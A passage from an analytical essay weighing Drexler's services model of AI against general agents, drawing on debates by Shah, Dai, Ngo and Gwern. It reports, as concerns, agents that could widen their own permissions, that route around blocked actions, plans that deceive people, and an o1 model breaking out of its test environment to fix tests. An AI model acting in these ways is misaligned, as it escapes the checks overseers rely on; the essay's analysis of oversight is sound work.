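The claim that reviewers would refuse outright to run autonomous code is no longer true of programmers, who have the most experience with it, because people now run such code routinely. Their refusals have become more specific. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% ruled out email and other personal information, and 56% ruled out full administrative control of the computer. Respondents were more willing than usual to let an agent work if it only read and changed nothing (98%), if it worked in an isolated environment (82%), or if they trusted the tool or its maker (57%).

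Some systems build these preferences in. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run large computations. At its "assist" level, the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies. This is almost exactly Karnofsky's tool. At the default level, "approve", the agent may edit files in the user's own project without asking, but it needs confirmation to write elsewhere or submit a computation. The designers were particularly concerned about files that store the agent's settings, because an agent that changed them could widen its own permissions. A boundary like this stops a new agent from getting more access than the old one, even if the user doesn't recognise that the plan involves building an agent.

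The filter formula therefore needs separate acceptance rates for different kinds of agent. Suppose that 4.5% of proposals launch a familiar agent with limited permissions, and 0.5% create an unfamiliar one that requests control of the whole machine. If reviewers accept 80% of the familiar kind, 5% of the unfamiliar kind and 80% of everything else, familiar agents make up 4.5% of the plans they carry out and unfamiliar ones about 0.03%. With these invented figures, review barely weakens the ordinary version of the claim, which concerns familiar agents, but greatly weakens the alarming version, which concerns unfamiliar ones.

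The 5% figure applies if the unfamiliar agent arrives as a single, recognisable proposal. It might instead need ten separate permissions, each of which looks like part of the job. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer would refuse at least one of them 77% of the time, and at the 5% rate seen late in long sessions, 40% of the time. These percentages are correct only if her decisions are independent, and somebody who is clicking without reading will probably click through all ten. A refusal may not be final either, because when auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the job. Some of the activity may also never reach the reviewer in a form she can judge. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, describing the sub-agents that a coding agent launches, said "you can't really perceive" what they are doing or which instructions they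 are following.

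## Meeting needs with many specialised services

Someone who decides not to launch an agent loses little if she can get what she wants another way. For example, she can buy paperclips from a shop instead of having an autonomous program get them. Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI could give people such alternatives for nearly everything, including very hard tasks. His *services model* challenges the need step of the argument, which assumes that nothing short of a general agent would serve as well.

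Drexler made his name in nanotechnology, and Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) draws a parallel between his work there and his view of AI. Others imagined nanotechnology as tiny machines that copy themselves, but Drexler recommended manufacturing with atomic precision. He likewise recommends an AI industry that produces useful systems, rather than the single self-improving system that others imagine.

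### From tasks to services

In Drexler's account, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Examples include translating a letter, proving a theorem and steering a car. Services also use one another. A system that designs aircraft might call on one that simulates airflow, which might call on one that solves equations.

People will eventually want a service that doesn't exist yet, so Drexler includes a service that develops new ones. A person who learns a skill changes her own brain, but an engineering team can add an ability by writing a separate program, without changing its existing ones. AI systems could likewise extend the collection's abilities without any of them modifying itself. Development is also divided among services. Some propose and design products, others attack them to find faults, and others predict whether people would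 approve of the results. Drexler counts a collection that can keep adding new abilities as generally intelligent, even if no single system in it is.

Specialised services have to work together, and Drexler's model for this is the modern company, where chemists, accountants, engineers and sales staff learn their jobs separately and managers need only some of what each of them knows. He found the same pattern in a 2017 translation system. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects.

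To match tasks with services, Drexler suggests describing both as lists of numbers, or *vectors*, and choosing the service whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the task's. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*. For a task t and a service s, each scaled to length 1, it is

t·s = t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + tₙsₙ,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Suppose the three numbers stand for plants, plumbing and paperwork. A request to keep tomatoes watered might be (0.8, 0.6, 0). An irrigation service at (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96, a gardening adviser at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.80 and an accountant at (0, 0, 1) scores nothing, so the irrigation service gets the job. A dispute over the water bill, at (0, 0.6, 0.8), scores no higher than 0.80 with any of them. If the system requires 0.9, it passes the request to the service that develops services. Real systems use vectors of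 tens to thousands of numbers, which they learn from data, and Drexler notes that online shops already match customers to billions of products in this way.

### Why he sees no need for a general agent

Drexler disputes two reasons people give for expecting general agents. The first is that self-improving AI will almost unavoidably become a general agent, but he points out that AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. The second is that general agents would be too valuable to resist. He maintains that they "offer no compelling value", because people want AI systems for what those systems do, such as driving a car or caring for a patient, and no single service needs every ability that AI could have. He still expects curiosity and old ambitions to draw people towards general agents, but thinks that military and economic competition do not in themselves require them.

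The agent he has in mind is a single autonomous system that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world. An assistant that orders plant feed, calls a plumber and disputes a bill is a general agent in the ordinary sense, but it need not modify itself or have goals of its own.

He also argues that general agents are harder to build than they sound. A single mind that learns whatever it needs would require some internal equivalent of thousands of services, along with ways of developing and coordinating them. Its builders would face all the work of the services model and would also have to fit the results into one system, with goals that motivate every useful task and no harmful ones. Separate parts are easier to manage because developers can test each one alone, control what information it receives and have rival systems check its output.

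One weakness of this comparison is that Drexler's services can, by definition, do anything a general agent could. He intends "comprehensive" in his model to mean the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", and the services include building such an agent. The open question is whether separate services can do the work as well and as cheaply as one system.

Whether many specialised services are simpler than a single system depends partly on how much the services have to communicate. Among n services there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for a hundred services. A single system might well be simpler if every pair had to exchange information, but there would be only 150 links if each service dealt with just three others. Drexler expects few links, because knowledge of ancient Greek helps little with organic chemistry or traffic planning.

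### One request, many parts

Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design, which he chose because it resembles the standard stories of AI escaping control. A good design system has to understand the world, make plans and talk with people, and a system with those abilities might manipulate its users. But he thinks the danger looks different once the work is divided into its parts. Suppose a commercial grower asks for a watering system for her greenhouse. In Drexler's scheme, the request would pass through these stages:

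| Part | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The grower's words and sketches | An informal description of what she wants |
| Specification | The informal description | Formal requirements, such as litres per hour and a budget |
| Design search | The requirements and a library of earlier designs | Candidate designs, simulated and scored |
| Screening | The best candidates and competing designs | Designs that are fit to build |
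| Development | Records of how finished systems performed | Better versions of the other parts |

The search generates a layout of pipes and valves, simulates it, scores it and tries another. It has no access to a bank account and doesn't need the grower's identity. The grower looks at the results, realises that she cares more about noise than she had thought, and changes the requirements.

None of these parts has the job of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the world. If developers also select the parts for efficiency, as Drexler proposes for bounded tasks in general, they will favour parts that spend no effort on anything outside their jobs. Human engineers divide the work similarly. Drexler expects real systems to divide it more finely, since designing a computer chip and designing a wing require different methods.

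The search resembles an agent in that it observes results and chooses its next step, but it acts inside a simulation and stops when the request is complete. Drexler treats cancer research similarly. Developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money and reviewing proposals are different jobs, and he finds it hard to imagine developers treating them all as one task for one system to learn.

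So a large request can be planned without a unified agent, but the finished plan may still include one. If the grower asks for healthy plants all season with no staff on site, the best-scoring design could be a robot run by a general-purpose AI model, and the search would return it just as it would return a valve. Only the screening stage or the grower herself could then reject it.

Services change what an agent has to compete with. In the earlier example, with success worth $100, an agent that tracked an online order was worth up to $2.90 because it raised the chance of success from 97% to 99.9%. If the shop starts tracking its own parcels and replacing lost ones, the order alone might succeed 99.9% of the time. Even a perfect agent would then be worth at most ten cents. Having many services available therefore makes plans to build an agent less attractive, even to a planner with no preference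 against agents.

### Services that make agents easier to build

Drexler accepts that the world could still be dangerous with specialised services. A comprehensive collection includes a service that builds useful agents with limited abilities, and the same tools could build autonomous, self-modifying agents that might threaten humanity. Each improvement in the services makes both kinds of agent easier to build. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevent it. He also warns that criminals could use the services, that companies could make their products more addictive, and that groups of interacting services might start to behave like an agent.

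Drexler hopes that powerful services will come first and help people defend themselves. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, questioned this in an exchange with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who had summarised Drexler's report in 2019. Dai asked why somebody wouldn't connect a few services into an agent as soon as the services existed, leaving no time to prepare.

Shah replied that bounded services connected in a simple way would not pursue anything over the long term. He imagined a "plan maker", which thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and a "plan executor", which carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and together they could tackle almost any task. Dai objected that a plan maker asked to cure cancer could still return a plan that deceived people or caused human extinction, even if it only thought for an hour. Shah admitted that he had been wrong. He said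 the dangerous subgoals would still be there, but they would be part of the plan rather than the service that wrote it. He felt that this made them easier to deal with, since people can read a plan, though he couldn't fully explain why.

The same thing happens in Veedrac's paperclip story, where a system with no ambitions writes a plan that creates an agent. Dividing the planner into services doesn't prevent this outcome. However, Dai's example is a very hard task, and he assumed someone had removed human review to save time. For an errand, an hour of bounded thought would more likely produce a plan that uses a shop or a tray of water.

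### One large system or many small ones

Shah agreed with Drexler that services would probably arrive before general agents, but doubted that services would stay ahead. He pointed out that machine learning researchers had often begun by dividing a problem into stages that people understood, then got better results by training one network *end to end*, so that it learned the whole job from input to output. This had happened in image recognition and language processing. Shah expected a single integrated system to beat a collection of services at most tasks once developers had enough data and computing power.

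Drexler answered that a broad set of tasks has no single "end to end" to train. Translation has one input and one output, but an economy has millions of each, and the connections among them are "more wide than deep". Shah thought people divide work so heavily mainly because human brains are small. One commenter proposed training two networks on unrelated tasks, such as playing a video game and translating Greek, then connecting their internal layers to test whether training strengthens the connections.

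Two years later, Shah gave a more qualified version. He expected that, at any given time, structured systems would handle the most complex tasks AI could do. Integrated systems would gradually take over those tasks, while people found harder ones for structured systems. This prediction has held up well. A single model now writes Greek and plans chemical syntheses, but in 2026 the hardest work still went to structured groups of agents such as Cogentic.

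Shah's argument applies to bounded tasks, such as translating a page, but it concerns how developers build a system. He thought it reasonable to expect that even opaque, integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans. For example, a company could replace fifty translation modules with a single network that still only translates.

In another exchange, a commenter asked what would happen if researchers discovered a single learning algorithm that worked for everything. The commenter thought developers could put it inside every service without making any of them more of an agent, because being general and pursuing goals are separate properties. An image classifier, for example, can become better and more general without ever considering whether to seize the other computers in its cluster. Shah mostly agreed, but he predicted that somebody would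 also build a general agent, because the algorithm would arrive before services had captured most of the economic benefits. His prediction is about what people would choose to build, and it doesn't imply that any particular bounded task would need the agent.

Ngo objects that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. His example of a task that is hard to divide is writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He accepted that an AI system might still have parts, but argued that requiring people to understand each part's job would make it much worse than a system that had learned its own structure.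 Without that requirement, the lobes of a human brain would also count as services, and nobody would consider a person safe for that reason.

An essay is a bounded task, the kind for which Drexler's argument is supposed to be strongest, and events have supported this criticism of it. A language model writes the whole essay, with no separate service for having the idea. Ngo also expected that if many services needed the same mental faculties, it would be more efficient to give all those faculties to one system that could learn new tasks quickly, which is close to a description of present-day models. He concluded that such a system would no longer be a service but the kind of general AI that people worry about. This conclusion doesn't follow so easily, because the system can have every faculty it needs for an essay and still stop when the essay is finished.

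Ngo's other points concern longer-lasting goals. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy, or on how another AI carries it out, a company has little reason to keep her. The AI systems may then merge into one with an unlimited goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and, by Ngo's account, considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo also worried about the "overseer" that assigns work to the other services. To manage complex plans, it would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to run for a very long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use every service to pursue them. An overseer that runs one greenhouse project and then shuts down would be much less worrying than one that runs a company indefinitely.

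### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known argument that AI agents will outcompete "tool" AIs is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to proposals for tool AI such as Karnofsky's. Gwern argues that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools.

They are more useful because people want results. Nobody asks for directions for their own sake, and most drivers would prefer to arrive without driving. People also slow a system down. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, then speeding up everything else can make it at most

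1 / h

times as fast. A trading program whose human supervisor causes half the delay can therefore never do more than double its speed. People may eventually make the results worse as well. In contests between teams of people and chess programs, the human players at first chose most of the moves. Later they chose among the programs' suggestions, and by around 2007 the programs were so good that games increasingly turned on human errors, sometimes as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

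Gwern thinks agents are more intelligent because choosing what to look at makes learning faster. Suppose a system must find the point on a moisture scale of 0 to 100 above which a plant's roots rot. With randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly 100 to locate the point to within one unit. If it can choose each example, it needs only seven, because testing the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time and 2⁷ = 128. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves. It became better than any person only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had reached.

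Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so its options include everything a tool can do. If T is the set of things a tool can do and A the larger set open to an agent, then

best result in A ≥ best result in T.

He notes that this requires an agent that can learn in which cases acting doesn't help. The inequality also doesn't show how large the gap is. For the tomatoes, the gap may be zero, yet the agent still costs more to run and can cause a flood in more ways.

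Nearly all of Gwern's examples are bounded, so his argument does apply to bounded tasks. But it works better against Karnofsky than against Drexler, whose services are free to act. A self-driving car steers without asking permission and is still a service, because its job ends at the destination. Many of the "actions" Gwern lists, such as choosing which example to study next or how long to keep calculating, also happen inside the learning process. They make a system better at its task without giving it any further goal. His economic argument does reach further, because if removing one human decision saves time, removing the next may save more.

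According to one reply to Gwern, agents have their uses, but the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict fixed data. Agents can then use this model, which has no goals, as an "intelligence forklift" for the most demanding work.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies encourage this because their users want it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. The task was bounded, but the model still showed initiative in completing it.

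### An owner who only wants money

In a comment on Drexler's later work, one reader accepted that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but argued that they would not satisfy every customer. Someone might want an agent that earns money in a completely open-ended way, with little or no supervision. A person who simply wants a larger bank balance has no particular task to give a service.

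The services model assumes that a client knows what she wants done, but the owner wants the agent to find opportunities, decide which are worth pursuing and move on when they run out. She could hire one service to suggest businesses and others to run them, but then she would have to make the decisions herself, which is the work she is trying to avoid.

The goal "Keep making me money" is also open-ended by design, so an agent pursuing it always has some use for more resources. A planner told to "Earn $500 by Friday" could finish the task by selling an old bicycle. The commenter gives a good reason for people to want general agents with lasting goals, which matters a great deal for AI risk, but this gives a planner no reason to create one for a bounded task such as getting a box of paperclips.

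Another commenter made a military version of the argument. In a conflict, the side that observes, decides and acts fastest has an advantage, and a single agent may do this faster than a group of services. People might therefore want trustworthy agents to guard against hostile ones. Someone replied that armies would rather have a cheap swarm of drones than the cleverest possible robot dog. War is open-ended and full of opponents, so it is very different from a bounded task like watering tomatoes.

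### What general models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, one month after Drexler's report appeared. In 2023 Drexler compared the report, section by section, with what had happened since. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general technology was translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions.

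He thought his overall picture had survived, because people still used AI for particular tasks. Developers took a general model and fitted it to a role through extra training or written instructions, which he summed up as "Generality facilitates specialization." But he conceded that language models had shown that one system could have a very wide range of abilities, and said this weakened his argument from complexity significantly, though not decisively. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He still saw little added value in them, but now thought people would probably develop them.

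*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, explains the economics. If automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating ten costs $10 trillion, and companies would automate tasks slowly, starting with the most profitable. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Once the general model exists, automation can spread very quickly. The figures are deliberately extreme, but they show why developers stopped training a new system for every job.

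The same article gives a reason for specialised models to survive. A large general model is expensive to run, so a company with a narrow job will want to shrink it as far as the job allows. Translation might need only a small model, while running a company might benefit from as much general ability as is available. The break-even formula for building an agent applies to this choice too. If adapting a small model costs $2,000 and reduces the price of each use from 2 cents to 0.2 cents, the adaptation pays for itself after about 111,000 uses. It is therefore worthwhile for a firm that sorts a million invoices a year, but not for someone with a single task.

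Drexler cited *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), which reports that much smaller models trained for particular tasks outperformed large language models. An agent system can therefore use a large model to decide what to do and small models for the routine steps, which is close to his original scheme of broad services calling on narrow ones. His service for developing services also has a counterpart in GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained the smaller model Luna rather than modifying itself, although Luna is a general model, not a specialist.

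The shared origin of these models weakens one safety advantage Drexler claimed. He wanted diverse systems to check one another's work. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* observes that most important AI systems will descend from a few base models, so a fault in one could appear throughout the economy. A system and its reviewer may then have the same blind spot. The article suggests that this is loosely balanced by the fact that a handful of companies are easier to regulate than thousands. A commenter disputed its claim that Drexler had correctly foreseen millions of AIs, arguing that millions of copies of GPT-4 are in an important sense one AI.

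### From services to structured workflows

Drexler's later essays focus less on specialised systems and more on how people organise general ones. For important tasks, he recommends "open agencies" over a single opaque agent. In an open agency, people give guidance and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems whose roles are visible. He had already written in 2023 that such arrangements, with fairly stable patterns of delegation, matched current developments better than his scheme for matching each task to the nearest service.

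*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective on 27 articles written over two years, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". It argues that people can steer even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. In an essay on his site *AI Prospects*, he writes that people don't have to trust systems more intelligent than they are.

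These essays no longer depend on narrow systems, which makes them easier to reconcile with the models people actually use. But as *How and why to read Drexler on AI* points out, Drexler says too little in them about when people might still want agents. In 2023 he predicted that the services which deal directly with people would interpret their intentions, coordinate other models and come to act as "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". He expected the architecture and development of these services to make them easier to monitor and correct than a single agent, and their failures to be milder because their goals would be limited and spread among many parts. However, the person making a request would see little difference between such a service and a well-behaved general agent.

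### General agents in bounded jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that people sell as a service. It gives them real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

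A freelance project is a bounded task almost by definition, with a brief, a fee and something to deliver, so the index shows general models, working as agents, taking over a market of services. Drexler was right that people would buy services, but the growth came from general-purpose agents and did not require a new specialised system for each kind of project. An agent at 41.3% still falls short of the professional standard on nearly three projects in five, so a client has to check the work. The index also compares agents only with people, and specialised software may do better on some of the same jobs.

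How many kinds of task a system can do is a separate property from how long it keeps pursuing a goal, though the phrase "general agent" tends to conflate the two.

| | Stops when the job is done | Keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow ability** | A program that solves a Rubik's Cube | A thermostat |
| **General ability** | An agent completing a freelance project | An agent told to keep making its owner money |

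Drexler's argument about value concerned agents with broad abilities and lasting goals of their own. Freelance work still doesn't require such agents, because a project gives the agent nothing to pursue after delivery. But agents with broad abilities and no lasting goals are now an ordinary way to buy services, and by the usual definition they are general agents. The claim that services make general agents unnecessary is therefore well supported if "general agents" means systems with lasting goals of their own, but the freelance results are evidence against it if the term covers any agent with broad abilities.

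The same model can be in either position. Moving an agent from the bottom left to the bottom right means giving it a standing instruction, letting it keep its memory and money between jobs, and setting it to restart when it finishes. With existing software, these are mostly settings. A planner that has to deliver paperclips by tomorrow gains nothing by choosing them, since an agent that stops tomorrow night would do just as well. But if the planner's goal doesn't cover anything after the deadline, the planner also gains nothing by including a step that switches the agent off.
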